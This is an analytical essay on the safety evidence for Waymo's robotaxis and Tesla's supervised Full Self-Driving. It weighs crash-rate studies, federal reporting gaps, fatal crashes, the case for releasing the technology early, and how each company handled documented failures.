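Waymo's researchers have published their methods and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarizes a study of more than 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Peer review is a check on the method, but the researchers worked for Waymo.

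Over the 271 million miles, injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, while front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it. Software can avoid driving into an intersection at the wrong moment, but it can do much less about a driver who hits the car from behind. We wouldn't expect such a large difference if Waymo's advantage came mainly from a benchmark that was too high everywhere, so the pattern is some reassurance that it didn't.

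### The insurance institute's study

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

Three researchers read the descriptions of driverless companies' crashes instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on its side. At least two of the three had to agree, and they treated "maybe" cases as reportable, which counted against the companies. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard.

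Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
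| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is almost meaningless because it is based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate there might have been anywhere from one-eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with an injury crash rate 84% below its benchmark.

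With 25 crashes in San Francisco, the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The comparison may also understate Waymo's reduction, because the human rate covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs where Waymo drove less. Waymo's own method adjusts for where its cars drove, and its benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the institute's 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of that gap.

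A reader who distrusts Waymo's benchmarks can compare its full count of injury crashes with the institute's uncorrected human rates, the combination of the two sources least favorable to the company. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin. The years of data don't match, but it seems very unlikely that the choice of benchmark accounts for the whole advantage.

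The study isn't fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage. It also relies on the researchers' judgment of short and often vague descriptions, though their classifications agree reasonably well with other evidence. Police involvement appears in the reports for 68% of the crashes the researchers judged reportable and 16% of the rest.

### Objections to Waymo's record

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. This biases the injury figures: in the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody on board. But it can't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes of all severities, including those without injuries. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk benefits the public, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cancel the benefit.

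Quartz (2026) mentions analysts who object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The comparison is still fair on this point because the benchmarks come from the same cities, but it doesn't show how Waymo would do in snow or on rural roads. The benchmarks exclude freeways, so any freeway miles among Waymo's 271 million would make its crash rate look slightly too good.

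Slow streets may also make Waymo look safer than it is, because crashes at low speeds injure fewer people. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average doesn't make a system "safe". The average is the right standard for predicting what happens if Waymos replace ordinary traffic, but a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a stricter one.

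We can also roughly compare the two companies by counting crashes that fire an airbag in the company's own car. Off the highway, Teslas with FSD had 240 such crashes in 706 million miles, or one per 2.9 million miles. Waymo had about one per 20 million miles. The cities differ, Tesla's count includes crashes that triggered other restraints, and some airbags don't fire in front of an empty seat. Those differences might explain a twofold or threefold gap, but probably not the sevenfold gap between these rates.

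### What the federal reports leave out

NHTSA designed the Standing General Order to give early warning of defects, not to calculate crash rates, so three researchers had to do a great deal of reading to produce a rate for one company. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and a count of crashes without miles can't show whether a system is safe. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi company, that were serious enough to report to the police, but they couldn't calculate its crash rate.

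The database also contains many duplicates. The researchers reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, some as trivial as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. This makes the data easier to compare with police reports, but it also lowers the total number of reported crashes even if driving hasn't improved.

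In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road type and operating conditions. In their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), they also complain that Tesla alone routinely conceals the details of crashes involving FSD as confidential business information. The order doesn't cover near misses either, or cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, though these could be the most informative events for a system with a supervisor.

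IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. This is a serious problem because the evidence for Waymo's safety depends on mileage data that the company publishes voluntarily and could stop publishing.

### When nothing has happened yet

The worst crashes are so rare that a fleet may not have had any. A record without one offers some reassurance, but how much depends on how far the fleet has driven.

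Let r be the true number of events per mile, and assume that it stays constant. As with the burning vehicles, the chance of no events in N miles is e^(−rN). We can rule out a value of r, with 95% confidence, if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

e^(−rN) = 0.05

rN = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/N

After N miles without an event, the true rate could still be as high as 3/N per mile. If a fleet has driven 3 million miles without a crash, we can conclude only that it probably crashes less than once every million miles.

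Tesla's European tests recorded no crashes in 793,000 miles, or about a million miles according to another part of the filing. Even a million crash-free miles can't rule out a rate of one crash every 330,000 miles. Based on the crash rates Tesla gives for people driving its cars by hand in Europe, human drivers would have about a one in three chance of covering the same distance and mix of roads without a crash. The tests would have exposed terrible software, but they can't show whether good software is safer than ordinary human driving.

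### What the miles can establish about deaths

In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million. Waymo had none in 50 million miles. By the rule of three, its true rate could still have been as high as one per 17 million, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below the human rate.

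Waymo has now driven twice that distance, but the rule applies only if there were no fatal crashes. Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and the combined rate corresponds to about three crashes, none, some or all of which could have been fatal. A similar calculation works if the number of fatal crashes is small but not zero.

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Highest plausible rate | Compared with human drivers |
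|---|---|---|
| 0 | one per 91 million miles | 50% lower |
| 1 | one per 57 million miles | 21% lower |
| 2 | one per 43 million miles | 5% higher |
| 3 | one per 35 million miles | 30% higher |

Human drivers would typically have six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo had two or more, that still wouldn't be enough evidence to rule out a death rate as high as theirs. Six may also be too high a baseline, because Waymo mostly drives on slower streets.

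The evidence on serious injuries and deaths combined is much stronger. Waymo had about three such crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, so its true rate is very probably at least 85% below the benchmark. Some cases may still be missing, because Waymo marks a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report. Still, it would be surprising if cars that so rarely seriously injure anyone killed people as often as human drivers do.

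Tesla has more than enough FSD miles to compare their death rate with the national average. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so the 4.4 billion FSD miles in the February figures would include about 50 deaths at the average rate. Chance would usually change that number by no more than about 14, so a reduction of a third, or about 17 deaths, would stand out.

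But Tesla doesn't publish a death rate for FSD. According to Koopman, Tesla argues that the automatic reports from its cars don't record whether anyone died. He replies that Tesla must report deaths to NHTSA anyway and could sample the records of its own insurance business. He's right that a company of Tesla's size could produce that rate, but it would still measure the software and its human supervisors together, on the miles where those drivers chose to use FSD.

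All these calculations assume that a fleet runs the same software throughout, but both companies keep changing theirs. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so a single version would have to run for about eight months without a fatal crash before its own record could show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

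## The cost in crashes and the case for releasing early

People have died in crashes with FSD switched on and in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Headlines about these deaths often conflate three claims. A system was *engaged* if it was on at the moment of the crash or, under the Standing General Order, at any time in the thirty seconds before. A car was *involved* if it was part of the crash, even if it was stopped at a red light when someone drove into it. The system *caused* the crash if competent driving would have prevented the crash. With a supervised system, the driver can also be a cause.

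Federal records usually establish the first two claims but seldom the third. Besides the 13 fatal crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path, NHTSA listed four fatal Autopilot crashes in which another vehicle was at fault and four that it couldn't classify. Even for the 13, NHTSA found only that foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role. Law360 reported that the driver of the Tesla that hit a house in Texas had overridden Autopilot.

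### Deaths with FSD engaged

NHTSA's records clearly tie FSD to two fatal crashes. One is among the 75 FSD Beta crashes in its Autopilot review, which ran to August 2023. The other happened on November 28, 2023, when a Tesla using FSD hit and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. That death is part of an investigation NHTSA upgraded in March 2026 over concerns that FSD fails to detect when glare or dust impairs its cameras, or to warn the driver in time. NHTSA was still evaluating those concerns and had not found that the software caused the death.

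The records on injuries are less complete. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into Teslas running red lights and driving the wrong way while using FSD, it listed 14 crashes that had injured 23 people and killed nobody, but it didn't separate serious injuries from minor ones. There is no federal count of serious injuries in crashes involving FSD.

*Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, an independent list by Tesla Deaths, included 65 deaths with Autopilot by October 2025 and attributed two of them to crashes with FSD. The true number of FSD deaths must be far higher. Owners had driven about 6.5 billion miles with FSD by then, and the national average for that distance is roughly 75 deaths. Either supervised FSD is more than thirty times as safe as ordinary driving, which even Tesla doesn't claim, or most of the deaths were recorded without mention of FSD.

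*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 crash reports for its driver assistance systems, about 85% of the industry's total. In almost all of them, Tesla has blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was inside the system's operating domain. It leaves the city, month, speed and exact time visible, so Lambert matches these to fatal crashes in the local news. A match is good evidence that a system was engaged in a particular crash, but not that it caused the crash, and the method finds only crashes that local reporters covered.

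The table combines the pedestrian's death with four crashes that Lambert matched. In all four, Tesla told NHTSA it had verified that the system was engaged.

| Date | What happened | Who died | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 28, 2023 | The Tesla hit a pedestrian in poor visibility | The pedestrian | FSD |
| July 6, 2025 | In New Jersey, the Tesla ran a stop sign and hit a car | The other car's driver, aged 82 | FSD or Autopilot |
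| October 6, 2025 | In Florida, the Tesla stopped in a freeway lane and a truck hit it | The Tesla's driver, aged 43 | FSD or Autopilot |
| October 31, 2025 | In Arizona, the Tesla stopped in a freeway lane and a pickup hit it | The Tesla's driver | FSD or Autopilot |
| March 25, 2026 | In Illinois, the Tesla turned left and hit an oncoming pickup | A passenger in the Tesla, aged 37 | Probably FSD |

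*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further matches, again with no way to tell which system was on.

The Illinois crash probably involved FSD because basic Autopilot can't turn left at an intersection. But *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) notes that we don't know whether the software or the driver made the turn. Tesla has video of the crash and data from the car, so it can presumably tell.

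### What the redactions prevent

It matters which system was on in the New Jersey crash, but Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, could establish only that it was either Autopilot or FSD. Autopilot is a highway system, so if the driver was using it on a county road, the car may have done roughly what Tesla built it to do, and the driver failed to brake. If the driver was using FSD, which is supposed to stop at stop signs, the software made a mistake that killed a man who was turning left.

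The freeway crashes are stranger because both cars were standing still in live lanes, as Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, the driver may have braked, or the car may have broken down. The driver may also have stopped responding, and the car may then have slowed to a stop, as Tesla designed it to. In that case the safeguard would have left the driver in the path of a truck, and Tesla would urgently need to change it. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell which explanation is correct.

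Without the software version, outsiders also can't check whether newer versions are involved in fewer deaths per mile. Tesla says the redactions protect confidential business information. A detailed description of a failure might help a competitor a little, but it is hard to see what secret a version number would reveal, and GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Popa adds that the Dutch authority that approved FSD sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

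Tesla's own knowledge of crashes has gaps too. It did not report the November 2023 death to NHTSA until June 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes limits in Tesla's internal data and labeling that kept the company from identifying such crashes consistently. Investigators suspect that Tesla underreported them for part of the period.

*Tesla ADAS Crash Reports Hit Record Highs*, a post by the Tesla accessories seller Basenor, reports that Lambert counted 57 deaths in the federal file for Tesla's systems by June 2026. Most of the reports list the severity as unknown, so the real total could be much higher. The count is neither an upper nor a lower bound on deaths involving FSD, because it includes Autopilot crashes and leaves out an unknown number of deaths.

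### Deaths and serious injuries in Waymo's crashes

Three people are known to have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo.

On January 19, 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a speeding SUV hit the line of stopped cars. The crash killed a passenger in one of the other cars and injured five people, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Shaban of NBC Bay Area found that it was the first fatal crash in federal records to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

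In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit its rear corner. He fell into the next lane, where another car ran him over and drove away. According to Waymo's federal report, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, the Waymo was moving at 8 miles an hour with its turn signal on.

In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas struck a man who had stepped into the street and threw him about 30 feet into the opposite lane. He hit the side of an empty Waymo that had already detected him and slowed to about 5 miles an hour. Police faulted nobody, according to Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026).

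Waymo's software was engaged in all three fatal crashes, but nothing published suggests that it caused any of the deaths. Two of the three occurred within the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven in its main cities by June 2026. By the earlier calculation, two deaths over that distance are still compatible with a death rate as high as the human one. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to publish a separate comparison for deaths.

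The recent serious injuries follow the same pattern. In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a stopped Waymo (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* has the federal report). Later that month in Los Angeles, a driver struck a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow line and hit a Waymo, and two of the Waymo's riders reported injuries (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). In three other crashes, the seriously injured people were in the vehicle that hit the Waymo: a speeding SUV in Scottsdale in June (The Machine Record), an SUV on the wrong side of the road in Los Angeles in September (The Machine Record) and a speeding car in Atlanta in October (The Machine Record).

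Waymo wrote these descriptions and has an incentive to emphasize what the other driver did. But they are specific enough that police reports or video could contradict them, and the same pattern appears in a larger sample. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) categorized 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or triggered an airbag.

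| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Only one of the 78 involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and might have been partly to blame. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, faster than a person could have. But the car was 40 feet from a zone with a 15 mile an hour limit, and a careful driver might already have been going slower.

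Waymo's other likely mistakes came from stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. Four vehicles got around it, but the fifth hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's crash rates exclude this crash because nothing touched the Waymo, although it is probably the clearest example in the sample of a Waymo causing harm.

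### Compared with what?

The net harm from a release is the number of crashes that happened minus the number that would have happened without it. Counting the dead and injured doesn't measure this, because most people who used FSD or took a Waymo would have traveled anyway, and some of them would have crashed. If the result is negative, the release prevented more crashes than it caused.

Tesla's February 2026 figures show 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion FSD miles. People driving modern Teslas manually have one per 2.18 million miles, so we would expect about 2,020 major collisions over the same distance. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that FSD prevented about 1,190 major collisions.

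Two things could shrink this number. Drivers may use FSD on miles that would have been safer anyway, which lowers the 2,020. Tesla may also miss more crashes with FSD than with manual driving, which raises the 830. Let *s* be how many times safer the FSD miles would have been even by hand, and *u* the factor by which missing reports shrink the FSD count compared with the manual one. Then:

Major collisions prevented = 2,020 / s − 830 × u

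The saving vanishes when s × u reaches about 2.4.

| Safer anyway (s) | Undercounting (u) | Net effect of FSD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,190 fewer major collisions |
| 1.33 | 1 | about 690 fewer |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | about 350 fewer |
| 2 | 1.2 | almost none |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | about 190 more |

The second row has some support from Tesla's European filing, where the different mix of roads made FSD look about 1.33 times safer than it was. The same is probably true here. Everything else, such as weather, traffic and missing reports, would then have to exaggerate FSD's safety by another factor of 1.8 to cancel the saving. That is possible, but 1.8 is a large factor, so FSD with a supervisor has probably prevented more major collisions than it has caused.

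Undercounting is probably the smaller worry. NHTSA estimated that Tesla gets data on only about 18% of the crashes that police record, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. But Tesla's cars are most likely to send data on the violent crashes that the company counts as major.

A net reduction in crashes can also hide a good deal of harm. If FSD prevented a net 1,190 major collisions, it may, for example, have prevented 1,500 and caused 310. The pedestrian who died in November 2023 might be alive if the car's owner had been driving manually, and that would be true even if FSD had saved a hundred other people.

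The comparison also depends on what else Tesla could have done. Manual driving is the right baseline for deciding whether to release FSD at all, but the way Tesla released it should be compared with a more careful release. Suppose a stricter attention monitor would have prevented a fifth of the 830 major collisions. Then Tesla's choice of monitor led to about 166 avoidable collisions, even if FSD was a net benefit from the start.

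The calculation is easier for Waymo because the gap is so large. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. The main complication is that they often drive without a rider, adding miles that the rider's own car would not have driven. If every two Waymo miles replaced only one mile of human driving, the expected number would fall to 29, still far more than three. Based on its injury rates, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before it caused more injury crashes than it prevented.

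If these rates hold elsewhere, each 100 million miles that people drive instead of Waymo means about 20 more crashes with a serious injury or death. That is the price of Waymo's caution once its cars are this good. (It wasn't the price in 2017, when nobody knew how good they were.)

### The RAND argument

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, argues for early release mainly because waiting could lead to more road deaths. Kalra and Groves compared a policy that allows automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They estimated road deaths under each policy over several decades, using hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. Early release usually led to fewer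 deaths. According to Semafor's summary, it could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows where the gain comes from. Suppose automated cars could drive a tenth of all American miles, and that human drivers would kill about 4,000 people a year over those miles. If developers hold the cars back, they take 15 years to make them 90% safer than human drivers. We count lives saved over 20 years.

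| Policy | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Wait 15 years, then release cars that are 90% safer | 18,000 |
| Release now at 10% safer, learn nothing from it, switch to the better cars after 15 years | 24,000 |
| Release now at 10% safer, and improve steadily to 90% within 10 years by learning from the road | 56,000 |
| Release now at 10% *more dangerous*, learn nothing from it, switch after 15 years | 12,000 |

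The head start alone would save 6,000 lives, which requires only a system slightly better than what it replaces. Learning would save another 32,000, but this more ambitious claim depends on how much faster the system improves because people are using it.

Waymo cites Kalra and Groves's RAND study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection, but its own release was much closer to the policies they argued against. Tesla's was closer to the early release they favored. The big difference is that they modeled cars that drive themselves, while Tesla's beta needed a driver to supervise it.

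### Does the system have to be safer first?

In the last row of the table, releasing early leads to 6,000 more deaths than waiting. FSD Beta would have belonged in that row or done worse if it had driven alone in 2020. Tesla can answer that it never drove alone, and that software and driver together can be safer than the driver even when the software is much worse. That is a good argument only if drivers keep watching, and Tesla had little evidence that they would before it gave the software to members of the public.

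It is also hard to know when a system has become 10% safer. Chance moves a count of 400 deaths by about 20 in either direction, so a 10% reduction from 400 would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance. At the national death rate, a fleet would have to drive more than 30 billion miles to record 400 deaths, nearly twice what Tesla's fleet had driven with driver assistance by November 2026. A regulator therefore can't apply the 10% rule to deaths before a release. It would have to use injuries or less severe crashes, which are more common, and assume that deaths fall with them.

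Two later studies compared Waymo's software with human drivers. In the first, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the software in place of each driver. It avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran the test itself, and a simulator can make the software look safer than it is, but this kind of study puts no one on the road at risk. In the second, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Even compared with people driving newer cars, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

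Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* draws a narrower conclusion than Kalra and Groves did. The essay argues for rapid expansion once a company has a record like Waymo's, and against opening the road to everyone. This avoids the problem of widely releasing a system that drives worse than humans, but someone still has to let a company drive tens of millions of miles to build such a record.

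### Does use make the system better?

The learning in the third row is an assumption, and Waymo's latest data show little learning. At the end of 2025, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Six months and 100 million miles later, the figure was still 82%, so the new miles were about as safe as the old ones.

Waymo was expanding into unfamiliar areas during those months, so keeping the same crash rate was itself an improvement. Better driving also can't do much to prevent crashes in which someone runs into a car waiting at a red light. Still, the unchanged rate suggests that further experience may now mostly help Waymo drive in new places rather than reduce its crashes per mile.

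The question matters more for Tesla because learning is the main justification for putting unfinished software on the road. Tesla could answer it by publishing crash rates for each version of FSD. The former labelers who spoke to Reuters described updates that fixed some behaviors and broke others, a pattern unlike the steady improvement in the RAND model.

We should also credit the public beta only with what Tesla couldn't have learned without it. That excludes what Tesla learned from shadow mode, which runs while customers drive by hand. Tesla could also have learned some of the rest from a few thousand trained drivers, who would have driven far fewer miles but with better supervision. Nobody has measured how much more Tesla learned from the public beta.

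### Can one crash set everyone back?

In the second row of the table, the gain from early release is 6,000 lives, and the cars that are 90% safer save 3,600 a year. If a terrible early crash led the public to reject automated cars, and so delayed the 90% safer ones by 20 months, it would erase the whole gain.

Semafor argues that Waymo could be shut down if it were responsible for a single death, and gives the example of KitKat, a San Francisco cat that a Waymo allegedly ran over. People called for Waymo to be taken off the road, which they wouldn't have demanded for a human driver who hit a cat.

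The best real example is Cruise. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise hadn't caused the first collision, but Alvarez recounts that its actions afterwards, including how it communicated with regulators, contributed to the company's shutdown.

But Cruise suffered most of the damage. Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco the next year. It has since been involved in three fatal crashes without having to stop operating, and after the one in Dallas it quickly published the car's speed and how far away it had detected the man. A jury has found Tesla partly responsible for a death involving Autopilot, yet FSD has more customers than ever. The fear that one crash could end the technology therefore looks exaggerated, though no driverless Waymo has yet clearly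 been at fault for killing someone. Such a death would help Senator Josh Hawley, who has already called for a ban on autonomous vehicles, make his case.

This objection affects the two approaches differently. The public seems more willing to blame the driver of a supervised car, which protects Tesla from a backlash but also reduces the pressure on it to fix the software.

### Who gets hurt

Of the five people in the table of Tesla deaths, two were driving the Tesla, one was a passenger in it, one was in another car and one was on foot. Five cases are too few to show a pattern, but they include every kind of person a release can hurt. The drivers chose to use the software and could have braked. The passenger may not have known it was on. The release did nothing for the person in the other car or the pedestrian except change their risk.

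All three people who died in Waymo's crashes were outside the Waymo, partly because each Waymo was empty. Waymo can show that people outside its cars are safer overall.

| Waymo's injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 |

These groups account for about a fifth of the injury crashes the benchmark predicts but about an eighth of those Waymo had. People who never chose the technology therefore seem to benefit from it slightly more than people in cars do.

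Passengers can cause crashes, though. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reports that in an earlier sample of 45 serious Waymo crashes, three happened because a passenger opened a door into someone's path, usually a cyclist's. Two of those three were among the seven crashes with significant injuries. Better driving won't prevent these crashes, but keeping the door locked while a bicycle approaches might.

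Tesla's headline figures can't show whether bystanders are better off. A car can kill a pedestrian without setting off an airbag, so the 830 major collisions may leave out some of the most serious harm to pedestrians. Separate counts of the pedestrians and cyclists hit by Teslas with FSD engaged and by Teslas driven by hand would show whether FSD protects people outside the car as well as its owner.

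## How known failures were found and fixed

Judging a release requires knowing how the company responds to failures as well as how often its cars crash. Three failures are documented well enough to trace from the first sign to the repair. Tesla's cars kept driving when glare, fog or dust obscured their cameras' view. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, and they also passed school buses that had stopped for children. All three failures drew federal investigations, so these examples don't include any fault that either company caught early and fixed quietly.

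### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also sent its cars software that was supposed to detect when the camera view had become too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

Detecting glare is hard because a blinded camera still delivers pictures, and a picture of bright haze can look a lot like an empty road. The program also has to avoid false alarms. Suppose dangerous glare occurs on one drive in 1,000, and the program catches 90% of those cases but gives a false alarm on 2% of all other drives. Over 10,000 drives, it would give 9 useful warnings and about 200 false ones, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. Tesla could reduce the false alarms by making the program less sensitive, but it would then miss more cases of dangerous glare.

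The fatal crash of November 2023 happened after two cars had collided on Interstate 17 in Arizona and blocked the left lane. According to KQED, a Toyota stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Model Y, which was using FSD, then hit the Toyota and one of the two. A 71-year-old woman died at the scene. (Arizona's police date the crash to November 27, federal records to November 28.)

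Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection program the next day. If Tesla had only just learned of the crash, its engineers responded quickly, and the problem was that the company had been slow to notice it. The other possibility is that Tesla already knew and did nothing about the program until it had to tell the regulator. The first explanation is plausible because Tesla has admitted trouble finding such crashes in its own data.

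NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, after four crash reports under the Standing General Order. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. An engineering analysis is the stage that can lead to a recall. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's answers had also revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

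Tesla reviewed the nine crashes and concluded that its update might have affected three of them and would have done nothing about the other six. Reviewing past crashes is a good way to test a fix, and Tesla deserves some credit for giving the regulator an unflattering answer. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it.

Tesla had meanwhile announced another remedy in an April 2025 earnings call, a "direct photon counting" capability that it said eliminated glare. That may be right about glare, where the camera receives too much light, but it is less clear how the capability would help with fog or dust, which stop light from reaching the camera.

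### What the regulator asked in July

As of July 2, 2026, NHTSA still didn't know which versions of Tesla's hardware and software had photon counting, or which could ever use it. It asked Tesla both questions that day in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Some older cars may never get this fix.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA thinks the document is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of driving with cameras alone. We can't infer the document's contents from its title. But if Tesla's engineers had evidence before the fatal crash that radar was making up for the cameras' weaknesses, the first sign of this failure came before November 2023.

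NHTSA also wants to see any tests Tesla did of how a 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert affected drivers' ability to respond. Tesla turned the alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A milder alert might be reasonable if most alerts were false, as in the example above, but a driver who is looking at a phone needs the warning most and can miss a silent yellow message.

NHTSA also asks about the company's publicity. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". An owner who believed him would have less reason to take over when visibility was poor. According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to act to prevent the crash.

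The agency also asked for the fleet's monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would let it calculate a crash rate instead of just counting crashes. An accurate rate would still require a complete count, and the gaps in Tesla's data make that doubtful. The same gaps would make it hard for Tesla to check its own fix. If the company can't reliably identify crashes that happened in glare, it can't tell whether the update has made them rarer.

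### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the cars had better information about planned closures. These details come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

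The first repair failed within a month. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. Better information about ramp closures wasn't enough this time. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* that one rider thought they would die, and that they received three free rides.

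On May 19 Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and fix the causes. On June 8 its Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo started to install new software on June 16, began to return cars to the freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones and gave them priority over other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car if the car might already be inside a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help in that situation.

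Thirteen Waymo cars had entered construction zones, but on only three dates. Cars on the same release run the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next six are likely to misread it the same way. Waymo therefore learns little more from seven cars at the same closure than from one. A fix that works perfectly at the closures from those three dates may still fail where the cones, signs and trucks are arranged differently.

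On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes both events and reports that a video of the second had circulated widely.

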